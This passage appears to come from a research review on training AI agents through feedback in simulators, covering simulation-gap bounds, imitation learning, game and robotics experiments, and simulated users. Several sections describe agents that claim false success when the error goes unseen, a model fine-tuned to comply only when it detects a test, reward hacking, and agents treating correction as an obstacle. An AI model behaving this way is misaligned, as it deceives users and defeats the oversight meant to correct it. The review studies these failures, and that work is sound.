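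Runs that are near copies of each other also count for less. Suppose a tester runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, with different wording each time, and the scenario alone decides whether the agent fails. The tester then has 30 independent results rather than 3,000, so the limit on the failure rate is 10%.

Testing can't reliably establish the rate of very rare failures, even in a perfect simulator. Kaur considers a tester who can run 100,000 independent trials and wants to distinguish one failure rate from another half as high. If the higher rate is below about one in 70,000, seeing no failures reduces the odds of the higher rate against the lower by less than half. A failure rate of one in 70,000 may still be too high for an agent that could empty a customer's account.

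### An agent that seeks out the simulator's mistakes

One difficulty with using the single number ε is that it counts differences that don't matter. Real customers almost never word a message exactly as a simulated customer would, so for free text the distance is close to 1 and the bound is useless, even if the agent treats "cheers" and "thanks" alike. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a simulator that leaves out the static on a background television. It predicts the scene badly but assigns every policy the correct value. A developer would need to measure only the differences that can affect the outcome, but identifying them requires already knowing something about how the agent behaves.

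The other difficulty is that training changes which situations the agent visits. A simulator doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma that averages the distance over the situations the policy visits in the simulator, so a faulty hotel tool doesn't matter if the agent only books flights. But correction changes the policy, so the average for the original policy may not apply to the corrected one.

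Suppose the simulated refund tool approves every request, the real one refuses every request, and everything else matches. At first, the agent asks for a refund once in 1,000 steps, so the average distance is 0.001, which adds 5 points to the failure limit of a 50-step run. The simulated customer praises refunds, so after training the agent asks for one refund in every run. The average distance rises to one in 50, or 0.02, even though the simulator hasn't changed, and this adds 100 points to the limit.

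Dann and colleagues call this simulator exploitation. Their remedy is to train an adversarial policy to find where the simulator's predictions are most wrong, and to improve the simulator against it. They prove that finding the policy that exposes the most error is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the error at each step. In continuous control experiments, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered to the policies. The approach looks sensible, but it needs real data from the places where the simulator is weakest. For a booking agent, those may be the places where an experiment would upset a customer.

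Dann and colleagues note that a learned reward has the same weakness. A low error on its training data doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, the reward model gave the soothing message a score of 3 when the correct score was 0. The starting agent hardly ever sends that message, so if the other scores are right, the average error over its replies is only 0.0003. But when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak, training made the message the agent's usual reply and made honest reports rarer than before.

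The soothing message scores 2 more than the honest report but starts out 3,000 times rarer, so it becomes the more likely of the two when exp(2/β) exceeds 3,000, which happens at any penalty strength β below 0.25. A low average error is therefore reassuring only if there is also a limit on how far training can move the agent.

Whether any of this matters depends on what the developer wants from the simulator. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025), reinforcement learning researcher Nan Jiang distinguishes a "digital twin" from a "vibe simulator". A digital twin must closely match the real system because the agent trained in it will be deployed. A vibe simulator is a cheap, rough imitation for testing whether a training procedure works. The developer then discards the agent trained in it and repeats the procedure on data from the real system. Success in a vibe simulator shows that the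 procedure is worth trying, and failure can rule it out.

Jiang noticed the difference between the two roles while discussing a wireless network with a collaborator, who objected that simulating the reflections of radio beams would be an enormous project. Jiang had only wanted a crude simulator to test the code. The two roles also allow different shortcuts. A digital twin can start the same booking twice to compare two runs, but a rehearsal for training on live customers should not, because a live customer's booking can't be restarted.

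Jiang thinks accurate simulators are hard to build where human psychology is involved, though language models that imitate users may help. A developer who corrects an agent against a simulated customer and then releases it is treating that customer as a digital twin. If the imitation is only good enough for a vibe simulator, the Tε bound will guarantee little about how the agent performs after release.

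### What an expert's corrections guarantee

A different bound concerns how mistakes build up within a run. Ross and colleagues compare DAgger, in which the expert labels the situations the agent reaches, with plain imitation of the expert's own runs.

Suppose a plain imitator departs from the expert in a fraction e of the situations the expert meets. After one departure, it may end up somewhere the expert never went and get every remaining step wrong. A run of T steps has T chances for a departure, each adding up to T bad steps, so the expected number of extra bad steps can be as high as T²e. If e is instead the rate of departures in the situations the agent itself reaches, the expected number is at most uTe, where u is the most bad steps that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In a run of 50 steps with an e of 0.2% and a u of 2, the first limit is 5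 extra bad steps and the second is 0.2.

DAgger finds an agent that meets the second limit, to within a constant that doesn't grow with T, but only under several assumptions. The expert must be able to label any situation the agent gets into. Some policy the agent can represent must fit all those labels well, or e stays high. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT. The proof also requires a well-behaved penalty for errors.

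Mistakes must also be recoverable. If the agent falsely tells a customer that the flight is booked, and the expert would correct it in the next message, u is small. But if the customer has already cancelled another flight because of the false claim, the expert can't undo that. In the worst case, u is as large as T, and DAgger's limit is no better than plain imitation's.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) narrowed the contrast in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They proved that the error of plain imitation can grow with T instead of T² when training penalises the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gives to the expert's action, which is how language models usually learn to copy text. The result requires that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and that the agent applies one rule throughout the run. Under those conditions, asking the expert for more labels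 can't improve the worst case without further assumptions. If the expert's actions vary, T² can still be unavoidable.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) still cites the older contrast as a reason to use DAgger with language-model agents. Foster and colleagues themselves expect learning from situations the agent itself reaches to help in practice, and think the theory's assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

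*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) supports them with a robotics result. When trained with 26,373 labels on the teacher's own runs, the robot succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes. With the same number of labels on situations the learner had reached, it succeeded in 87.8%. Even with 111,555 labels on the teacher's runs, it succeeded in only 78.8%, so the source of the labels mattered more than their number.

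All these limits apply to the setting where the expert did the labelling. If that setting was a simulator, the simulation gap still has to be added.

### Corrections that come with a certificate

In a few cases, a developer can calculate in advance how many corrections an agent will need. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, taught robots a safety limit from corrections as simple as "left" or "right". Their robots use model-predictive control. At each step, the robot plans a short way ahead using a model of its own motion, carries out the first action of the plan, and plans again. Every plan must obey a safety rule that keeps a weighted sum of chosen features below zero. The robot isn't given the weights the user has in mind.

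The robot begins with a box containing every combination of weights it considers possible, and acts on the combination at the centre. If the user pushes it to the left, the robot discards the weights under which that push would have made the plan worse. It also discards those under which the plan was already unsafe, assuming that people correct a robot before it crashes. Then it acts on the combination at the centre of the remaining region.

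With the right definition of the centre (the middle of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside), Xie and colleagues prove that each correction removes at least a fraction 1/r of the remaining volume, where r is the number of unknown weights. After K corrections, at most (1 − 1/r)^K of the box remains. But the weights that would satisfy the user take up some volume themselves, and valid corrections never remove them. The process must therefore reach acceptable weights within

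K = ln(volume of the box / volume of a ball inside the acceptable weights) / −ln(1 − 1/r)

corrections, rounded up. For a simulated pendulum with two unknown weights, Xie and colleagues put the limit at about 17. Over 50 runs with computer-generated corrections, the method needed 12 on average, while a rival method that also used the size of each correction needed 240.

The certificate depends on what the developer assumes about the user's possible intentions:

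- Some combination of weights on the chosen features must express what the user wants. If the features describe the wording of a message but not whether a ticket exists, no weights will do.
- The acceptable weights must fill some volume, so a user who would accept only one exact combination is excluded.
- The acceptable weights must lie inside the starting box.
- Corrections must point the right way on average. A robot that acts on them one at a time can lose the right answer for good through a single mistake.

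The method can sometimes detect that the box contains none of the acceptable weights. Xie and colleagues prove that, in this case, the remaining region shrinks towards the edge of the box as the number of corrections grows without limit. In practice, the program checks whether its estimate is close to the edge, which is a rule of thumb because the proof doesn't cover a finite number of corrections. In a pendulum test with a badly placed box, the program stopped after seven corrections and reported the problem.

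The certificate also covers only the weights. If the robot's model of its own motion is wrong, a plan that should satisfy the user's rule can still end in a collision. K grows at least as fast as the square of r, so although two weights take a dozen corrections, a thousand would take millions. A language model has billions of weights that don't correspond to features anyone chose, so nobody can specify the starting box for one.

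### Two agents that no feedback can tell apart

Without a restriction on an agent's possible intentions, no amount of feedback in the simulator is guaranteed to tell them apart. Suppose one agent, Candid, reports every failed booking. Another, Cautious, reports a failure only if the customer can see the error, and otherwise claims success. In the simulator, the customer can always see the error, so both agents report every failure.

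Both agents start from the same request and agree on every situation in the simulator, so they give each first action the same probability. Because the simulator responds only to what has happened, each possible next situation is also as likely for one agent as for the other. The same holds at every later step, so the two agents have the same probability of producing any complete run. Because the user judges only the runs, any pattern of praise and correction is as likely for Candid as for Cautious. If a test based on that feedback passes Candid 99% of the time, it also passes Cautious 99% of the time, no matter how many runs it uses, how strict the user is or how long the comments are.

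*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states formally that passing a test identifies only a class of policies that behave alike under the test and may behave quite differently elsewhere. The class can include policies that react to signs of being tested. To show that such a policy can exist, Santos-Grueiro applied ordinary fine-tuning to a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. The resulting model complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but behaved differently when a prompt with the same meaning lacked the signal.

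The problem can arise even if the two agents don't agree perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers inputs that are rare in testing but common in deployment. Suppose the error is hidden from the customer in one simulated run in 10,000 but in one real run in ten. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 tests would include no such run, in which case Cautious would look perfect in testing but mislead a tenth of its real customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a broadly similar gap between performance in pre-release tests and in real use.

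This is consistent with the Tε bound. When ε is small, real runs seldom leave the situations the simulator covers, so Cautious can seldom behave differently. The argument matters when the simulator leaves out something that is common in real runs.

It also doesn't show that training is likely to produce Cautious. Feedback can't favour one agent over the other, so the result depends on the starting policy, how the network generalises to new situations, and chance. A developer can make feedback distinguish these two agents by hiding the error from the simulated customer in some runs and having a separate check supply the correction, but other pairs will differ in something else that the simulator lacks. Santos-Grueiro concludes that full verification would need information beyond behaviour, such as signals from inside the model.

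### What reinforcement instils

People who accept all of this still disagree about which agent training tends to produce. Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of brain-like AI, takes a pessimistic view in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He is responding to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, who suggest that future agents should learn mostly from their own experience. The agents' reward would combine measurements from the world and adapt to the user's feedback. For a user who wants to get fit, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's satisfaction would adjust the formula.

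Byrnes argues that no reward of this kind produces an agent that cares about the user. An agent can increase the step count by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes the user's approval, a capable enough agent can get more of it by pressuring or manipulating the user. Using feedback to choose among many possible reward formulas doesn't help if each of them would lead to bad behaviour. Good conduct during training wouldn't prove that the agent cares about the user either, because an agent that cooperates whenever it benefits from doing so might not cooperate otherwise.

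The same post describes "the usual agent debugging loop", in which developers train the agent, see what it does, change the reward or the environment if it misbehaves, and try again. Correcting an agent in a simulator is a version of this loop. Byrnes agrees that the loop works now and will keep working for some time, but argues that it fails once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle and hides whatever would provoke it. Earlier warning signs might not help much, since developers would train them away and believe they had solved the problem.

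In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes works through a simpler case, in which a person rewards the agent by pressing a button that the agent can see. Because the press reliably comes just before the reward, the agent learns to want the press. The agent will do useful work to get the press as long as work is the easiest way. If it finds a way to seize the button or manipulate the person, it will do that instead. A user's praise in a simulator is also a visible event that comes just before a reward, so the same worry would apply to any agent that learns this way.

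A reader of that post replied that even the wish for the button might not last. Drug addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, so a clever agent could end up trying to remove its craving, or pursuing something only loosely related to the button. Byrnes answered that addicts have many other drives competing with the drug, and that the scenario assumes a developer has switched such drives off. That assumption seems doubtful for an agent that has already learned much from preference data. But if the reader is right, the agent's motives are harder to predict and no safer.

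A more hopeful reply is that trained dispositions often generalise. Before a language-model agent enters the simulator, it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people who admit one mistake tend to admit others, and preference training has made honest replies fairly common. A correction then strengthens a disposition the agent already has, and the simplest extension of "report this failure" may well be "report failures". The update doesn't require the agent to form a separate wish for praise.

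Byrnes accepts much of this for the language models of 2025. These models take most of their behaviour from people, so their apparent kindness is some evidence of how they will act, with exceptions such as prompts designed to bypass their training. But Byrnes also saw a small and increasing amount of ruthless behaviour where capabilities came from reward instead of imitation. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) predicts that such failures will return on a large scale with a new kind of AI whose reward is written in code.

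So the two sides mostly disagree about what kind of agent is being corrected. Byrnes assumes an agent that gets its abilities and motives mainly from reinforcement, and chooses plans by how much reward it has learned to expect from them. The hopeful reply assumes that the agent remains largely an imitator of people, and that the corrections are too few and too mild to replace what it learned from people. Long reinforcement training moves a language-model agent from the second kind towards the first, and no one has proved at what point the change becomes dangerous.

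Good behaviour in the simulator can't show which goal an agent has. An agent that wants customers to know about failed bookings and an agent that wants praise will both report the failure, as long as honest reports earn praise. They behave differently when a false report would please the customer more and nobody can check it.

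## Experiments in games, driving and robotics

Experiments can measure how an agent's behaviour changes after feedback, but they can't determine what the agent wants. Games, driving simulators and robots suit these experiments because researchers can define a harm in advance, such as a fall from a ledge, and count how often it happens. The counts are precise, but they don't show how well feedback works against harms that nobody has defined.

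### Blocking mistakes before they happen

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn without making any serious mistakes. Two of the researchers acted as overseers. An overseer watched a new agent play an Atari game, slowed down to give them time to react, and blocked any action that was about to cause a "catastrophe". The program then substituted a safe action and penalized the agent. After four and a half hours, a neural network trained to imitate the overseer's decisions took over as the "Blocker", and the agent played at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

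Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of three games. In Pong, a catastrophe meant moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it meant shooting one's own defensive barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on an agent that earlier training had rewarded for moving the paddle too close to the bottom. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the death rate fell from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames.

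An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed. A player who dies at the right moment can repeat part of the first level, which earned the agent more points than moving on to the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of dying on purpose, and deaths stayed rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently didn't detect the danger in that unusual position, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. A developer who had stopped testing at 15 million frames would have seen only a few brief spikes in the death rate. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

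When the researchers stopped blocking but kept the penalty, agents in all three games continued to cause catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, this seems to have happened because the agent forgot what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a forbidden action drifted between one in a billion and 30% as training continued. When its weights were frozen and it always took its most probable action, it made no further attempts to take a forbidden one. An agent released with fixed weights wouldn't forget in this way, but one that keeps training for other tasks might.

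The method's main weakness is the human time it needs, which Saunders and colleagues estimate as:

watching time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120, or a little over four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid most catastrophes and attempted one only every 100,000 observations, collecting the same number would have taken 110 days. An agent already trained on preference data may well make mistakes this rarely, so a person waiting to correct them would mostly watch it behave well. One remedy the researchers suggest is to seek out catastrophes.

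### Judging behaviour that never happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, found a way to do this without causing the catastrophes. In their method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), the user judges imagined behaviour, and the agent acts only afterwards. Of the experiments in this section, those with ReQueST come closest to correcting an agent inside a simulator. The method works as follows:

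1. A program records what happens when an agent acts in the training environment, and trains a model to predict each next situation from the current one and the agent's action. This model is the simulator.
2. The program keeps several reward models and uses the simulator to construct four imagined runs. They are the run that the reward models disagree about most, the run they score highest, the run they score lowest, and the run least like anything the user has judged so far.
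3. The user labels each step of these runs as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. The reward models train on all the labels collected so far. The program then constructs new runs, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied with what the reward models count as good and bad.
5. The agent starts work. It uses the simulator to predict the results of possible actions and chooses those with the highest predicted reward.

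The highest-scoring run shows the user what the agent would try to do if it started work now. In the earlier booking example, this run could reveal the overrated soothing message immediately, and the user could correct its score before training made the message common.

Runs on which the reward models disagree can distinguish goals that lead to the same ordinary behaviour. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a driver must choose between letting a train hit several people and diverting it towards one. Two drivers with opposed moral views act alike when one track is empty, so only the case with people on both tracks distinguishes them. An imagined run with a hidden booking error could also distinguish Candid from Cautious, but only if the simulator can produce such a run and one of the reward models already favours Cautious's reply.

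An imagined run can also be too strange to judge. ReQueST therefore chooses each run to maximise

usefulness + λ × log(probability of the run according to the simulator)

where a larger λ produces more realistic runs. In a car-racing game, the method worked best when every step had to follow the simulator's predictions. In a simple navigation task, it worked best with λ at zero, which let the program ask about places that the agent would hardly ever reach by itself.

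That navigation task was also the main test of safety. A scripted user, which always gave the true labels, taught an agent to reach a goal without entering a trap. The agent always started far from the trap in training, but in the test it started in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. Reddy and colleagues found that ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe position and that the agent never entered the trap. For comparison, they showed the user the agent's own attempts in the training environment, much as Christiano and colleagues had done. Those attempts rarely went near the trap, so the reward model recognised none of the unsafe positions, and the agent got caught in 75% of test runs.

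The researchers designed the task so that ordinary runs would rarely reveal the trap. The result shows that an agent can learn from imagined runs what its own behaviour doesn't reveal, but not how often real tasks require this. The starting point changed between training and testing, but the rules of the world stayed the same. The agent also collected its first recordings by acting at random, which would be unacceptable on a real road.

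### Contractors, apples and a cliff

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced both the random exploration and the scripted user with people. The agent moved around a 3D arena, which it saw in first person, and had to eat up to three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

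Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying not to fall. Their 15,000 recordings trained a simulator that predicted what the agent would see next. Contractors spent another ten hours judging clips generated by the simulator, drawing a curve with the mouse to show how good or bad each moment was. They judged 500 clips of random behaviour, then 200 that the program had built to have a very high or very low predicted reward. Most of the human effort therefore went into building the simulator, and more than about 250 judgements brought little further improvement.

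The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by standard reinforcement learning on the true score ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, depending on the size of the arena, and all the remaining falls were by contractors as they made the recordings. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, the finished agent was about as safe, because it had learned to avoid the edge from recordings in which the contractors only came near it.

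This won't work where there are no warning signs before an accident. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a slight change in grip could make it drop and break the cup.

In another version, the distance between two blocks in the arena set the standard agent's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level, and it barely collected apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, though it sometimes touched the blocks in the smaller arenas. Pushing the blocks apart resembles seizing the reward button, the behaviour that worries Byrnes, and here feedback on imagined runs mostly prevented it. But the contractors had instructions to mark closeness to the blocks as bad. The researchers warn that future systems may tamper in ways people can't recognise.

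The agent also needed help beyond the contractors' feedback. The contractors rewarded it for being close to an apple, so its best policy would have been to stand beside one for ever, like the booking agent that never pays. The researchers therefore wrote a rule that added a large bonus when a nearby apple disappeared. When the feedback consisted of simpler labels (good, unsafe or neutral), the agent struggled to eat even one apple, because only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten.

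This experiment tests whether lessons transfer, because the agent planned in a learned simulator and then acted in the arena that the simulator imitated. However, the arena was itself a computer program, and the simulator had learned from 10 million frames of it.

### Getting more from each correction

When a driving instructor takes the wheel just before a crash, the correction covers one moment, but the learner might have kept making the same mistake for several more. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) also applies each correction to those later moments.

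One experiment used MetaDrive, a driving simulator. A program predicts where the car will go in the next second if it keeps repeating the action it is about to take, and shows the path on screen as a line of dots. If the path leads to a crash, a person takes over with a gamepad. The program records the person's action as better than the car's, in the current situation and in the next four predicted ones. The car's policy is trained to satisfy these preferences and to copy the person's driving.

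Training with a human driver took 12 minutes and 10,000 steps, and the person drove for 2,900 of those steps. The car then reached its destination in 76% of runs in driving scenes it had not trained on. With the best rival method, it arrived in 46% of runs after 4,900 steps of human driving. A policy trained only to copy 20,000 steps of human driving never arrived, while the human expert arrived in 95% of runs. Cai and colleagues also ran the experiment with a trained driving program instead of a person, and the car succeeded in 81% of runs. Success fell to 42% without the preferences and to 4% without the copying.

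Corrections can extend only so far ahead, since steering left may be right for the next few steps and wrong after that. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the agent falls short of the person, and the bound includes two opposing errors. Extending corrections further covers more of the situations the agent will reach, but it also applies more of them where the person would have acted differently. In MetaDrive, success peaked when corrections extended four steps ahead and declined when they extended further.

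The method assumes the person always knows the right correction, and the person must still decide when to take over. In *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan allowed for less reliable teachers. They recruited students with little or no experience of MetaDrive and added random delays and speed changes to make the car harder to control.

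A separate program, the gating agent, decides when to request the student's help. The student says whether the request was justified, drives for a short stretch, and says whether that stretch went better than their previous one. The gating agent learns from these answers. The driving agent gets a reward of −1 for whatever it did just before each request. It never copies the student, so it doesn't learn the student's bad habits.

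After 20,000 steps, 7,900 of which involved a student, the agent succeeded in 40% of runs on new maps. The best method that had students watching throughout reached 19%. The students also found the work much less demanding, and the agent had 51 dangerous events in training, compared with 55 to 74 for the other interactive methods. In testing, though, the agent averaged 5.8 collisions or other safety violations per run, against 3.9 for the runner-up. This may be partly because the agent drove further before its runs ended.

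PVP, a rival method tested in both studies, reached 46% with the human drivers in Cai and colleagues' experiment but only 17% with Xue and colleagues' students, despite twice as many training steps. The experiments may differ in other ways, but this gap is a reason to doubt that results from skilled, attentive teachers will hold for ordinary users. The same doubt applies to results from a simulated user that never tires or reacts late.

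### Repairing a faulty reward

A developer may already have a reward formula that is mostly right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the formula and learn what to add to it:

repaired reward = original reward + learned correction

An agent first trains on the original reward. A judge then compares its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one copied from existing practice. The program updates the reward correction to fit the judge's preferences, the agent trains on the corrected reward, and the cycle repeats.

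Suppose the original formula scores a run 10 when self-driving cars block a motorway slip road and 7 when they let other cars join, but the judge prefers the second run. The program could fix the ranking by lowering the 10 or raising the 7. It is biased towards lowering the 10, because reward hacking usually exploits a score that is too high. It is also designed to leave the reward unchanged where the formula's ranking already matches the judge's.

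The researchers tested this in four simulators with known faults in their rewards.

| Task | Fault in the original reward | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic rules | Ignored the political cost of lockdowns | Keep strict lockdowns even when infections were low |
| Giving insulin | Put saving money first | Sacrifice the patient's health to cut costs |
| Controlling motorway traffic | Rewarded average speed | Block the slip road |
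| Watering tomatoes | Counted tomatoes that only looked watered | Visit a sprinkler that made them look watered |

A script generated all the preferences from the true reward. After two rounds of repair, the method outperformed every other method on three of the tasks and matched the best one on the traffic task. By the end, it had matched or outperformed them all, including methods that learned a reward from scratch.

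When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained agents for longer on the repaired rewards, the traffic and pandemic agents did as well as before or better, but the insulin agent eventually got worse. As with the Road Runner Blocker, a correction that works at one point in training may fail when the agent has had longer to search for a way around it.

Feedback can also help when the agent has only recordings to learn from. Poole and Lee (*Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, 2026) had an agent imitate a mixture of good and bad demonstrations, and marked particular actions as good or bad. A bad mark adds a penalty proportional to the probability the agent gives the marked action, and a good mark adds one proportional to the probability it gives all the other actions. These penalties can be added to many kinds of imitation learning, and the agent doesn't have to act during training.

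Poole and Lee tested their method only in simulation. In a navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal by an approved route, and a person marked 50 poor demonstrations. In three other tasks, simulated bodies had to hop, swim or walk without exceeding a speed limit, and a script did the marking. The method reduced violations by up to 98% compared with the same imitation methods without marks.

Poole and Lee measured violations in the navigation task using hazards hidden from the agent and placed to penalise leaving the approved route, so they had decided what counted as misbehaviour before collecting any feedback. Saunders and colleagues likewise chose the catastrophes in advance, and Rahtz and colleagues told their contractors to give the cliff edge low ratings. These results are good evidence that a modest amount of feedback can reduce a harm that people have already identified. They are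 weaker evidence that feedback would correct a booking agent, which could mislead customers in ways that its developer hasn't considered and its simulated user doesn't test for.

### From the simulator to a physical robot

All the safety results so far come from computer simulations. Robotics researchers test agents outside the simulator but mostly report whether the robot finished its task, not what it damaged.

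*TRANSIC* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a robot arm in simulation on four skills needed to assemble a small table. A person then watched the physical arm attempt each task and took control when it went wrong, making 1,043 corrections over 227 attempts. The results table gives the success rates in 20 trials per task on the physical robot. "Varied simulation" means the researchers randomly varied the simulator's conditions and data so that the policy would cope better with differences between the simulator and the real world.

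| Task | Corrections | Simulation alone | Varied simulation | Simulation, then corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the tabletop into a corner | 62 | 10% | 35% | 100% |
| Reach for and grasp a leg | 434 | 35% | 60% | 95% |
| Insert the leg | 489 | 0% | 15% | 45% |
| Screw the leg in | 58 | 0% | 35% | 85% |

The corrections raised the average from 11% to 81%. Policies trained only on demonstrations with the real robot averaged 23% at most, so the simulator was a valuable starting point. The method of learning from the corrections also mattered. TRANSIC leaves the original policy unchanged and trains a second one to predict the adjustment the person would make, along with a switch that determines when to apply it. Methods that trained a single policy with extra weight on the corrections averaged 46% at best, and Jiang and colleagues found that these methods tended to erase what the robot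 had learned in simulation.

In TRANSIC, however, the person corrected the physical robot, not the simulated one. The paper is therefore better evidence for continuing to correct an agent under supervision after it leaves the simulator than for finishing the corrections beforehand.

Later results follow a similar pattern. In *ReDex* (2026), human corrections on a physical robot hand raised its success at flipping a block from 4 to 20 out of 25 trials. *DEXTERA* (2026) reports that policies trained only in simulation succeeded in 29% of physical trials on average, and that adding a limited number of physical demonstrations to the training data raised this to 62%. On one task, the researchers also replayed movements that had succeeded in simulation, and all 30 replays worked on the physical robot. This suggests that the simulated physics was accurate enough for that task and that the policy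 failed because it responded incorrectly to visual input.

Some improvements made entirely in simulation carry over to physical robots. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), a program called Bob refined a robot arm's policy in simulation, either alone or against an adversary called Alice. Refining it against Alice raised success on the physical arm from 40% to 100%, and from 0% to 85% under two kinds of disturbance. *LoRN* (2026) describes a method that learns in simulation to steer an existing robot policy. Steering raised the physical robot's success at putting a cube in a bowl from zero to six out of ten attempts. Neither study used human feedback, so they support training in a simulator but not correction by a user.

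Robots usually score higher in simulation than in reality. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared several policies in matched simulated and physical trials, and each did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Of the 67 pairs of trials with different outcomes, 57 succeeded in simulation and failed in reality. One policy put an object in a bin in all nine simulated trials but only three of nine real ones, largely because the real bin was much lighter and easier to knock out of place. These results directly measure the simulation gap that the Tε bound allows for, and they show that a seemingly minor detail can cause much of it.

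Simulation predicted the ranking of policies more reliably than their scores. *SO-101 Bench* found that comparisons between policies in simulation also held on the physical robot, and *H2RBench* (2026) found that training methods ranked in almost the same order in both settings. But *H2RBench* trained separate policies for simulation and for the real robot, so its result helps a developer choose a training method, but not predict how a finished policy will transfer. A developer with several corrected agents could reasonably use a simulator to choose between them, but would still need real trials to estimate how often the chosen one fails.

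Even a policy described as trained in simulation may depend on real data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that "zero-shot" transfer usually means only that nobody fine-tuned the policy on the target robot. Developers may still have used real data to set up the simulator or to choose which version of the policy to release. In TRANSIC, the initial training included 59 matched pairs of real and simulated 3D scans so that the policy would learn to treat the two alike. When Jiang and colleagues left that step out, the average success rate after corrections fell from 81% to 55%.

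## Experiments with simulated users

Robotics researchers can weigh a bin or scan a room to make a simulator more realistic, but a booking agent's simulator also needs a customer who decides what to reveal, what to believe and when to complain. Developers usually have a language model simulate the customer. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) give the usual reasons: researchers have limited access to people, a program can hold as many conversations as training needs at low cost, and people don't have to use a half-trained assistant.

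The language model often both writes the customer's messages and supplies the feedback that the agent learns from. If the messages are unrealistic, the agent practises on the wrong kind of conversation, and bad feedback can teach it the wrong lesson even from a realistic one.

### How to build a user

The simplest simulated user is a general-purpose language model prompted to play a customer with a particular goal. In τ-bench, the predecessor of the test that Advani examined, the goal might be a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent has to work out the goal from the customer's messages, then use its tools without breaking the company's policy.

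A simulated customer who corrects the agent also needs preferences and a rule for when to object. *TellOnce* gives each simulated user a profile of lasting preferences, with conditions and exceptions. For example, a traveller might want to hear about every failed payment unless the agent has already fixed it. After the agent responds, the program interprets the exchange, picks out the preferences that apply, decides whether to object, and checks again for violations it missed. If it finds a violation, it writes an ordinary message about what the agent did; otherwise it writes nothing.

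The simulated users' wording also needs correcting, because language models tend to write fuller and tidier messages than people do. Suh and colleagues tried several remedies, including telling the model to avoid too much detail, opening each conversation with a real person's first message, and adding a random character description, such as someone impatient who expects short answers. They compared these role-played users with a fine-tuned user, a model trained to write the human side of WildChat, which is a large collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots.

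### Knowing when to object, and why

*TellOnce* includes a direct test of whether a simulated user objects when a person would. The test uses the working histories of five AI researchers, with 357 moments when the researcher corrected an agent and 433 similar moments when they did not. The simulated user objected at 95% of the moments when the researcher had and stayed silent at 94% of the others. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real corrections it found with the share of its objections that were right, was 0.906 out of 1.

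The simulated user did much worse at objecting for the right reason. When the researcher had made a correction, the simulated user's message recovered the preference behind it only about 67% of the time. An agent trained on these messages would often receive a well-timed complaint about the wrong thing. For example, if a researcher objected because the agent had left debugging files behind, the simulated user might complain that the agent's summary was too long.

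The timing may also be less reliable than the F1 score suggests, because nearly half of the test moments were corrections. If a person would object at only one moment in 20 in ordinary work, and the simulated user kept the same error rates, it would make about five objections in every 100 moments that the person shared and about six that the person did not.

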